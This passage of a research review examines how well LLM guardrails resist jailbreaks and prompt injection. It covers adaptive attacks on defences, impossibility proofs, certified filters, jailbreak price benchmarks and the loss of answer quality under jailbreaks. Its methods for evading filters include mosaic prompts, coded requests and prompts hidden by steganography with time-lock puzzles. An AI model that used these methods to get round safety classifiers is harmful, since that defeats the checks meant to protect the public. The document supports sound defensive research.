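That is a serious adaptive test, but it covers only attacks based on GCG. Evolutionary search and human attackers don't need gradients, so MTK may be weaker against them. The threshold also allowed MTK to flag 5% of harmless prompts, whereas Anthropic's latest classifiers would have refused only 0.05% of traffic. If the threshold were set to flag fewer harmless prompts, MTK would miss more attacks.

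### What has held up, and against how much effort

Two more studies from 2026 extend adaptive testing to agents. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 defence set-ups for web-browsing agents. A language model rewrote deceptive pop-ups using the defence's feedback, for at most ten rounds and without access to any weights. On average, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reported a better result for SkillSonar, which guards agents against malicious add-ons. After three rounds of adaptation, attacks on private data succeeded 8.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% without the guard. For attacks on the integrity of an add-on's specification, the guard reduced the rate only from 53.3% to 43.3%.

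The table lists the defences that kept a substantial part of their protection.

| Defence | Protects against | Attacker's effort | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTV | Jailbreaks | Full knowledge, 13 times the computation | 7% |
| MTK | Jailbreaks | Full knowledge, 1,000 GCG steps | At most 19% |
| Sanitizer | Prompt injection | Seven templates, then ten rounds of rewriting | 30% |
| SkillSonar | Prompt injection through add-ons | Three rounds of refinement | Up to 43% |

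In all four cases, the developers of the defence also designed the attack. They know where to look for weaknesses, but they have little reason to keep looking after a good result. JBShield's own developers reported a result of 0% before Derya and Sunar tried a different loss. RTV and MTK still need the same kind of outside test.

Some agents reliably stop certain attacks by planning all their actions before reading any untrusted text, so that the text cannot add new ones. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out because their attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The restriction makes the agents less useful. In figures that Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite, no attacks succeeded against one such system, CaMeL, but it completed only 54% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83% for an undefended agent. The approach also has no obvious counterpart for jailbreaks,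 where the user's own request is the attack.

### Research defences and commercial systems

Commercial chatbots have more protection than most of the systems in these tests. Model Armor is a Google product, but most of the other defences came from research papers. Nasr and colleagues tested each one separately, whereas an attacker who gets past one classifier on a commercial service may still face refusal training, a second classifier and account bans. The researchers also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, which many real attackers lack.

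In 2023, Jain and colleagues argued for capping the number of model evaluations an attacker can use in tests of this kind. Searching for suffixes takes so much computation, they reasoned, that a defence is valuable if it greatly increases the amount needed. They also regarded resistance to an attacker who can see every part of the system as an aspiration, since companies keep their models' weights secret.

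Nasr and colleagues instead test to find out whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. They follow a long-standing security principle and assume that the attacker knows the design and has enough computing power, so that a defence doesn't look good only because the attack was weak.

Their attacks needed little computation. For every combination of model and defence on AgentDojo, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. A cap of a few hundred queries would have changed few of the results, so the objection about unlimited computing power is weak here. The attackers did have other advantages, such as access to the filters' confidence scores and accounts that nobody closed.

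The objection about layers is stronger. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries, at least 6,000 times the median query counts on AgentDojo. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the size of the gap suggests that results for simple defences are a poor guide to the effort needed to break a commercial system. The attack still succeeded, so the extra protection did not make the system strictly robust.

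*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that combining several independent signals is better than improving a single one, because the attacker has to evade all of them at once. However, Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of filters, though they give no separate success rates for the combinations. They still consider filters useful for stopping unskilled attackers.

Robustness also depends on how the developer combines the signals. JBShield blocked a prompt only when two alarms went off, so an attacker had to silence just one. A system that blocks after either alarm forces the attacker to silence both, but it also blocks every harmless prompt that sets off either one. Two independent detectors that each flag 5% of harmless prompts would together flag 9.75%. Adding detectors this way is practical only if each one has a very low false positive rate.

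### When the developer moves again

A company that runs a service can update its guardrail after attackers adapt to it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail in commercial use that searches live traffic for its own failures, sends some of them to people for confirmation and retrains on the results. It argues that lists of rules do not match attacks in new forms, that a store of past attacks cannot contain one that nobody has seen, and that systems that retrain only when they detect unusual text can miss harmful requests that look ordinary. Readable suffixes got past the perplexity filter because they also looked ordinary.

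An update such as retraining may block prompts that worked before, but it may also introduce weaknesses that the old version lacked. An adaptive test of the old version can't reveal these, so the developer has to attack the new version from scratch instead of resending the prompts that worked on the old one.

A defence can still be useful after attackers learn to evade it. Jain and colleagues suggested that developers use the perplexity filter to decide which prompts need closer checks, or to help identify malicious users, instead of blocking everything it flags. False positives then require some extra computation but do not interrupt anyone's work, and attackers who want to avoid attention have to keep their text readable.

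## Whether the impossibility proofs apply to deployed systems

A successful adaptive attack shows that one particular defence fails. Some theorists have tried to prove that whole classes of guardrail must fail. Others have built filters and proved that, in narrow cases, no short adversarial suffix can defeat them. All these proofs concern simplified mathematical versions of a chatbot, so they apply to a real service only if their assumptions fit it.

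### Making a rare behaviour likely

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a limit on refusal training. They treat the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the two parts give to a text, and α is the ill-behaved part's share before anyone has typed anything. Training can make α tiny, but a prompt changes the shares. If a text is more typical of the ill-behaved part, its presence in the prompt is evidence that the ill-behaved part is writing. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of that part after a prompt s are

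α / (1 − α) · P₋(s) / P₊(s)

The proof assumes that each sentence drawn from the ill-behaved part raises the logarithm of the second ratio by more than β on average, however long the text already is. At least one prompt must do as well as the average, so some prompt of n sentences multiplies the odds by at least e^(βn). Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the ill-behaved part never averages above some negative score γ. Under the theorem, a prompt exists that pulls the whole model's average below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

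n = (1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

In plain words, if a bad behaviour keeps any probability at all, a long enough prompt can make it likely.

Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Llama models that log(1/α) is 18 to 30 and β is 5 to 20. If log(1/α) is 18, the ill-behaved part starts with a share of about one in 66 million. With β = 5, each sentence multiplies its odds by 148, so its share is about 5% after three sentences, 88% after four and 99.9% after five. This agrees with the formula, which gives 4.8 sentences for ε = 0.01. Even with the values least favourable to the attacker, log(1/α) = 30 and β = 5, the attacker needs only eight sentences.

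Because the bound is logarithmic, more training of the same kind helps very little. Making α another 148 times smaller means the attacker needs one more sentence. Generating 1,000 responses and showing the user only the best-behaved one adds 1.4 sentences. A system prompt helps more because, under some further assumptions, the length the attacker needs grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt.

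The researchers tested the theory on Llama-2-13B-Chat, with agreeableness as the behaviour. They couldn't extract the model's ill-behaved part, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used its sentences as the prompt. The original model turned disagreeable after a few sentences, close to the three they estimated from the theory. A system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

A limit on prompt length would therefore be useless as a defence, because it would have to restrict prompts to a few sentences. The assumption about β is more doubtful. If each sentence added only 0.1 instead of 5, the five-sentence prompt would need 240 sentences, and if the effect faded as the prompt got longer, the formula would no longer hold. Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before fine-tuning. They conjecture that fine-tuning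 may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

The ill-behaved part also has to stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt. That is plausible for a tone of voice, but a model that keeps a hostile tone does not necessarily give correct instructions for a chemical weapon.

The theorem also does not account for safety classifiers. The prompts in the proof consist of sentences typical of the ill-behaved part. For the prohibited lemon cake, such a prompt would be full of lemon cake recipes, and an input classifier would probably block it. Other prompts might get past both the classifier and the refusal training, but the proof does not show that such prompts exist.

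### Judging what an output means

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters instead. It starts from Rice's theorem. If a rule permits some program behaviours and forbids others, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether its behaviour is permitted.

Suppose a program carries out a long calculation and then deletes the user's files. To determine whether it will delete them, a filter has to determine whether the calculation ends. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Chatbots write programs, so no filter can correctly classify all their possible outputs.

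Glukhov and colleagues concede that their impossibility proof does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and read and write texts of limited length. Rice's theorem also rules out only a filter with neither false positives nor false negatives. A filter that blocks every program it can't verify never lets a forbidden one through, but it also blocks many permitted ones.

They therefore prove a second theorem, for outputs of at most n tokens. Let Σⁿ be the set of all such outputs and A the set that the filter allows. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes. They also require the filter to treat a coded version of a forbidden text as forbidden if the user can decode it. If the filter sees only the output and does not know which codes the user knows, then

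A = ∅ or A = Σⁿ

The filter has to allow either every text or none. Suppose it allows a weather report and forbids a lemon cake recipe. Some reversible code swaps these two texts. The user may have told the model to use that code, in which case the weather report encodes the recipe and the filter has to forbid it. The same argument applies to every other allowed text, so the filter has to forbid them all.

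The attacker's role in this argument is unrealistic, because nobody can define a code that swaps the recipe for a weather report without already having the recipe. Real attackers need a general code, such as a cipher, and its output usually looks encoded. A developer can block unreadable text if it accepts some false positives, such as blocking programmers' requests for encoded data.

The theorem also covers only filters that look at the output alone. Glukhov and colleagues note that it does not apply to filters that also read the prompt, and that they did not consider filters that use the model's internal activity. Anthropic's newer system has both kinds. The exchange classifier reads the prompt with the output, and the linear probe reads the model's internal activity.

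Their remaining argument also applies to those systems. A user can ask in separate conversations how to bake a plain sponge, how to grate citrus peel and how to make a lemon glaze for biscuits. Each answer is harmless, but together they explain how to make a lemon cake. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts. A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot detect the combination, and stricter thresholds help little because each piece is harmless.

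The most extreme version of the attack is impractical, but it shows how little an output filter can guarantee alone. In this version, the filter allows only two responses. The user lets one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and asks for the forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a 3,000-character recipe would take 24,000 requests. The model would have to accept every request and compose exactly the same recipe each time without writing it down. The developer would also have to miss all the requests.

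Ordinary mosaic prompts, which split a forbidden request into permitted pieces, are practical only for users who know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that someone who assembles a text from single letters must already know the text. A skilled programmer can split a malicious program into harmless functions, but non-experts would find it much harder to split up a chemical process they do not understand. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security and use access controls and user monitoring.

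### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Most safety classifiers are smaller than the model they protect, because checking every request with a large one costs too much. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can be fatal. Let G be a source of varied, innocent prompts, nearly all of which a filter F has to accept. For every such G, there are a source of harmful prompts G′, about as fast as G, and a model M′ that obeys them, such that for every filter F much faster than M′

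Pr[F accepts a prompt from G′] ≈ Pr[F accepts a prompt from G]

The filter therefore has to accept the harmful prompts or reject the innocent ones.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers designed for messages that nobody can read until a certain amount of computation has passed. The solution to one such puzzle is

f(n, r) = r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where n is the product of two large prime numbers. Someone who knows only n has to square r, square the result and so on, t times in a row, and extra computers do not speed this up. Someone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut. If n has 2,048 bits and t is a billion, the author of the puzzle needs about 3,000 multiplications and the solver needs a billion. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut of their own, so the theorem depends on this assumption.

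The hidden prompts then work in three steps:

1. G′ encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. G′ writes a prompt the way G would, but uses these bits wherever G would make a random choice. If G would follow "mix the flour with" equally often by "butter" and "oil", then "butter" can stand for 0 and "oil" for 1.
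3. M′ reads the bits back from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle sees only random-looking choices, which every innocent prompt also contains.

Limiting prompt length would not be a natural way to avoid the impossibility result. At one bit per choice, n and r alone take about 4,000 choices, so the prompt would be long but feasible. The attacker also does not have to search for harmful prompts, since G′ produces them about as fast as G produces innocent ones.

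The proof may not apply to deployed systems because its model, M′, contains a procedure for decoding hidden messages, which no developer would knowingly build into its own chatbot. The theorem shows that a weaker filter cannot protect every possible model, but it does not show that any commercial model is among those left unprotected. Ball and colleagues admit that M′ may be contrived, but they reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, and mention a flaw that thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) builds on the theorem to attack filters in commercial systems, where the main model can also process inputs that a smaller filter can't.

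The theorem would not apply to a filter as strong as the model, but running a second copy of the model on every request would roughly double the computation. Ball and colleagues say a filter this powerful would also raise the same safety questions as the model itself. Using the strong filter only on suspicious requests, as Anthropic's cascade does, would not help if the lighter first stage failed to flag an attack.

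The first stage of Anthropic's latest design, however, is a probe that reads the main model's internal activity. If the model decoded a hidden request, the decoded request would be somewhere in that activity. The theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it does not apply here, but a simple probe might still fail to detect the request.

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters, including ones more powerful than the model. It concerns outputs whose harm no efficient program can recognise. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. The theorem is therefore less relevant to most jailbreaks, because an attacker who wants a usable recipe needs one that people can read, and a classifier can usually read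 it too.

The stronger proofs about prompt filters apply to models that share a secret key with the attacker or publish a key for attackers to use. Those proofs would matter if someone had sabotaged the model, but an ordinary jailbreaker has no such key.

### Filters that rewrite prompts

Some defences paraphrase or otherwise change a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. Ball and colleagues show that this can also fail, using a connection to watermarking, which hides a mark in a model's text. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, so can a request hidden in a prompt.

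*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) contains a more general proof about such defences, which it calls wrappers. Let f(x) be the harmfulness of a prompt x, τ the highest acceptable value and D(x) the rewritten prompt. The theorem assumes that D leaves safe prompts unchanged and that prompts form a connected space on which D is continuous, meaning that tiny changes to a prompt cause only tiny changes to the result. Then there is a prompt z with

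f(z) = τ and D(z) = z

D leaves safe prompts unchanged, however close they are to the threshold. Because D is continuous, it also leaves the prompt at the threshold unchanged. A borderline prompt may do no harm, but under stronger conditions a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold after rewriting.

The continuous theorem doesn't cover a classifier that blocks requests, because real prompts consist of discrete tokens and the classifier jumps between allowing and blocking. In the version for finite sets, a wrapper that makes every prompt safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This hardly restricts developers, because a chatbot that gives every forbidden request the same refusal is meant to discard the differences between those requests.

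### Which guardrails the proofs cover

| Guardrail | Wolf and colleagues | Glukhov and colleagues | Ball and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes, if β stays large | No | No |
| Input classifier | No | Programs and mosaic prompts | Yes, if much weaker than the model |
| Output classifier that reads only the response | No | Coded text, programs and mosaic prompts | Only harm that is hard to judge |
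| Exchange classifier | No | Programs and mosaic prompts | Only harm that is hard to judge |
| Probe on the model's activity | No | Not considered | No |
| Batch-level monitoring | No | Not considered | No |

No single proof applies to a service that combines all these layers. That doesn't make such a service strictly robust, and red-teamers have found universal jailbreaks of several layered systems. The proofs are most useful for showing which designs to avoid, such as an output classifier that isn't given the user's request.

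### A filter with a guarantee

Proofs can also favour the defender. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, describe a procedure called erase-and-check that provably withstands every adversarial suffix of up to d tokens, where d is chosen in advance. The procedure runs an ordinary filter on the whole prompt, then removes the last token and checks again, repeating this until it has removed d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

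If an attacker adds a suffix a of at most d tokens to a request x, one of the shortened versions is exactly x. Writing E for the result of the whole procedure, we get

E(x + a) ≥ h(x) for every a of at most d tokens

With d = 20, the procedure needs 21 checks to cover all of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes. This is strict robustness, but only against a small class of attacks.

The procedure is guaranteed to catch at least the share of harmful requests that the filter catches when no suffix is added. Llama 2, used as the filter, flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests, so the procedure catches at least 92% of them whatever suffix of up to 20 tokens the attacker adds. It let 97% of harmless prompts through. A small classifier that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned for the task flagged all 120 harmful test requests and let 98% of harmless prompts through.

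The procedure has to check far more versions of a prompt if the attacker can add tokens in other places. The table shows roughly how many for a 1,000-token prompt.

| Tokens the attacker may add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20, anywhere | 20,000 |
| Two blocks of up to 20, anywhere | 200 million |
| Up to six single tokens, anywhere | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |

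Kumar and colleagues' test prompts were much shorter, averaging about 14 tokens. Even so, the small classifier needed 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered tokens, compared with 0.3 seconds for two.

More checks also mean more chances for a false positive. If the filter wrongly flagged one version in 1,000 and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block 2% of harmless prompts and 20,000 checks would block nearly all of them. In practice the errors overlap, because the versions share most of their text. The small classifier, which was trained on shortened prompts, still let 98.3% of harmless prompts through when the procedure erased blocks of up to 30 tokens.

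But Anthropic's latest classifiers block far less than 2% or 3% of harmless prompts. The harmless prompts in the test were also easy, on subjects such as Halloween and Marie Curie.

The guarantee does not cover attacks that add more than d tokens or reword the request. If someone asks for the lemon cake in verse, erasing tokens does not recover a plain request the filter would recognise. The certificate therefore protects against suffixes like those GCG produces, but not against most readable jailbreaks that people write.

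Kumar and colleagues also tried faster versions without a guarantee. Checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts still caught more than 90% of GCG attacks, but those attacks targeted only the classifier, not the whole procedure.

### Randomised smoothing

Many other certificates come from randomised smoothing, which researchers developed for image classifiers. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If the winning label has a large enough majority, no change to the image below a certain size can overturn it. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the method does not carry over directly to text because a token can't be adjusted slightly. Versions for text therefore delete, hide or replace parts of the prompt.

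SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, changes random characters in N copies of the prompt and goes with the majority of the results. If each altered copy fails as a jailbreak with probability q, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) · qᵗ · (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the N copies. With ten copies, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time if q is 0.8 but only 37% of the time if q is 0.4. Voting strengthens the defence when most of the altered copies fail and weakens it otherwise.

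The certificate in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning it stops working once at least k of its characters change. That may be true of a string of gibberish, but a request in verse can survive a few spelling mistakes, and an attacker can search for a suffix that survives them too. The proof therefore covers only attacks that meet this assumption, and the developer cannot make attackers use those.

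Kumar and colleagues show that requiring a majority of flags instead of one would also halve the longest suffix erase-and-check can certify, from d tokens to d/2, or from 20 to ten. One flag is enough because the method only has to stop harmful prompts from passing as harmless, and nobody gains by making a harmless prompt look harmful.

The number of copies is another obstacle. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts it at tens to hundreds of thousands for each input. If a model took one second per response, 100,000 copies would take about 28 hours. The paper shows how much of the guarantee remains with fewer copies. It also adds a step that sorts the model's responses into classes, because smoothing applies to labels, not free text. *CluCERT* (2025) filters the prompt first, aiming for stronger guarantees with less computation, and its guarantee applies to the filtered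 text.

### Existence and search

An attacker has to find a successful prompt, not just know that one exists. Wolf and colleagues' formula gives the length of a prompt but not the number of attempts needed to find it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible prompts made of five 20-token sentences, and the theorem could be true even if only one of them worked.

Their proof helps somewhat with the search. Under an additional assumption, most sufficiently long texts from the ill-behaved part work as adversarial prompts, so someone who could draw text from that part would hardly need to search. In their experiment, the disagreeable copy of Llama 2 was a good enough substitute for that part, but they made it by fine-tuning the target model itself. For a closed model, an attacker would have to use a copy of some other model and hope that its prompts also work on the target.

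To prove that a guardrail is as secure as a good cipher, one would have to show that every search for a successful prompt is slow. No certified defence comes with such a proof. Erase-and-check shows that no short adversarial suffix will succeed, but it doesn't show that searching for other successful prompts is slow. Cryptographers have no complete proof for their most widely used ciphers either. They trust those ciphers because capable people have tried for decades to break them and failed, whereas attackers have broken most published guardrails soon after trying.

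## What a jailbreak costs the attacker and what it gives

Nobody has proved that searching for a jailbreak must be slow, so researchers have to measure how much time and money it takes. Whether a jailbreak is hard enough to find also depends on what the attacker gets from it. A jailbreak that is easy to find does little harm if the model's answers are poor or the attacker could get the same answers elsewhere. In June 2026, a dispute over how useful one jailbreak was to attackers took Anthropic's newest public model offline for more than two weeks.

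### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, has compared the price of a jailbreak across companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They started from 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

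Each combination went through up to three rounds in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. In the first round, the researchers tried it on eight prohibited requests and dropped it if it worked on fewer than four. In the second, it had to work on at least half of 24 new requests. To count as a universal jailbreak, it then had to work on at least 54 of the domain's 72 requests, or 75%. The early rounds saved money and should have eliminated few good attacks, since an attack that works on 75% of requests would fail the first round about 3% of the time.

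An attempt succeeded if the response passed all three automatic graders, which checked that it helped with the harmful request, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
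| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

About one in 16 random attacks on Grok 4.5 was universal in at least one domain, compared with one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's success rates were far higher, at 77% and 46% respectively, mainly because the red-teamer left out techniques that rarely help. Random and expert-guided attacks still tended to succeed on the same model-domain pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten pairs. A developer can therefore use inexpensive random search to see where an expert would probably get through.

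The cost of a jailbreak also varies by domain within a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the project, puts it at $24 for cybersecurity, Grok 4.5's weakest domain. Grok 4.5 improved on its predecessor in biology, where the expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In every other domain, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more.

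The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They are better for comparing models than for predicting what anyone would spend. Timm and colleagues say that calculating them differently changes the amounts but not the ranking.

### What no successes in 1,000 attacks shows

Suppose that a share p of all the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks of Fable 5. The chance that 1,000 random combinations all fail is then

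(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

With p = 0.3%, this is about 5%. According to the statistical rule of three, if n attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So the success rate of random attacks of this kind on Fable 5 could be up to 0.3%. At that upper limit, 300,000 of 100 million combinations would be universal jailbreaks, and an attacker picking at random would need about 333 attempts on average to find one.

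The rule does not apply to the 500 expert-guided attacks, because one person chose them rather than sampling them at random. They still add evidence, since attacks from the same list worked so often on the other two models.

Mistakes by the graders make the zeros somewhat less impressive. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 responses by hand, they found that the graders had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At these rates, an attack that truly worked on 90% of requests would get a measured score of

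0.9 × 0.764 + 0.1 × 0.023 = 69%

and would miss the 75% threshold. In biology, where the graders missed about a third of real jailbreaks, even a perfect attack would score only about 67%. The ten biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 did pass, so the graders must miss fewer answers from some attacks than the average suggests. Still, a zero in biology is weaker evidence than a zero in cybersecurity, where they missed only 11.4%.

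A more important limit is that Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks. They left out GCG and other methods that refine an attack using the target's responses or internal activity, because running them on every model and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, which are the ones with results of zero.

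### Expert hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, measures the effort needed for a jailbreak in hours of expert work. The 10 minutes and seven hours that Davies compares are the times it took to jailbreak two systems with guardrails against biological misuse, one of the best-defended domains. The second took about 40 times as long because the testers had to develop a new technique. AISI expects a novice would need far more time than its experts did.

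AISI's results for 2026 models are in a similar range. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks where the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version stopped the attack.

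AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety documentation. OpenAI says it blocked the specific attacks before release, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

These times do not show whether guardrails got weaker or stronger between 2025 and 2026, because the seven hours were for biology and the six hours were for cybersecurity, where harmful and harmless requests overlap more.

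FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI had managed to break versions of both. The results are compatible because FAR.AI sent fixed prompts in a chat, while AISI's experts could learn from each failure and also attacked the models during long tasks. OpenAI also had time to block the attacks AISI reported before FAR.AI's tests.

At $500 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000, less than a quarter of FAR.AI's $14,000 lower bound for random search. The flag-only attack on Anthropic's classifiers cost about $330 in queries, though it took months to develop. An attacker with the right skills would not use random search, so the $14,000 figure applies to someone who has a collection of known tricks and little idea of how to improve them. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are much better protected against that kind of attacker than the other two models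 are.

### How much ability survives a jailbreak

An attacker can get past the guardrails and still receive poor answers, because the jailbreak makes the task harder for the model. Researchers call this loss of answer quality the jailbreak tax. In 2025, Kristina Nikolić and colleagues measured it for eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku and found losses ranging from almost nothing to more than 90%.

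Cunningham and colleagues report that jailbreaks greatly reduced the accuracy of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one jailbreak and to 49% under another. Guessing would score about 25%, so an attacker using the first jailbreak would have received answers only slightly better than guesses.

More capable models lose much less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty participants and professional red-teamers who had attacked real guardrails. The questions came from five multiple-choice tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology. They were harmless, but the researchers used them to estimate how well a jailbroken model would answer harmful ones.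 For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, since a real attacker would also look for the wording that works best. They defined the loss as

loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

A model that drops from 60% to 40% therefore loses a third of its ability. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in the study, lost 33.1%. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it could reason for as long as it needed. Even with a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without one. An attacker may get better answers from a strong model through a jailbreak than from a weaker model that has no guardrails.

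Part of the reason is that many of the jailbreaks disguise the request in a code. Haiku often failed to decode the question, so it could not answer it. Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku could not. In a check of three models' responses, successful decoding correlated with correct answers at 0.79.

Jailbreaks reduce performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recalling facts. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave an agent task to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, and a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average.

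Small losses in accuracy can add up over a long process. Suppose a model normally gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, and the steps are independent. It gets all ten right in 35% of attempts. If a jailbreak takes away 7.7% of its accuracy at each step, that falls to 16%, compared with 28% for a loss of 2%. An attacker who notices a mistake can ask again, so the real effect depends partly on the attacker's knowledge.

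The loss of ability from jailbreaks that still work matters more than the average loss, and most of the 28 no longer got past Anthropic's classifiers. The strongest was AISI's automated attack, which Anthropic's researchers ran against the company's deployed system. It got 92% to 100% of 25 prohibited biology requests past the classifier on three protected models, and all three kept more than 95% of their ability. Opus 4.6 lost 2% when reasoning at full length. The next best attack got up to 84% of requests past the classifier and reduced the model's ability by 10% to 14%. The complex codes that evaded the classifier often enough to be useful reduced ability by about a third.

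Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse. The conclusion is inconvenient for Anthropic, where they work, which makes it easier to trust. But they studied only Claude models, and choosing the right answer from a list is easier than writing a procedure that works in a laboratory. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers it obtained from Grok and Gemini were correct. It argues that these answers were probably useful, relying partly on Zhu and colleagues' result, which nobody tested on those two models.

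### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the cybersecurity guardrails. According to the company, the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff attacked the guardrails for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak.

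Anthropic received the US government's export-control order three days after the launch, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 that evening.

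The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's guardrails. Anthropic says that the order did not explain the security concern in detail and that officials had described the evidence to it only verbally. In its first statement, the company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor flaws that were already known.

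On 30 June, after reviewing the report with Amazon and the government, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

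Anthropic concludes that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. That description fits the flaws better than the demonstration, because Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 list exploit development among the activities it means to block. By those rules, the guardrail seems to have failed in that one case. If Anthropic's comparison is right, though, the failure gave an attacker nothing that a much weaker model would not have provided.

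Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique. When it blocks a request, the service sends the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws. An attacker could therefore still get much of the same information, while programmers get more false positives. If Anthropic's own account of the risk is right, the fix can't have added much security.

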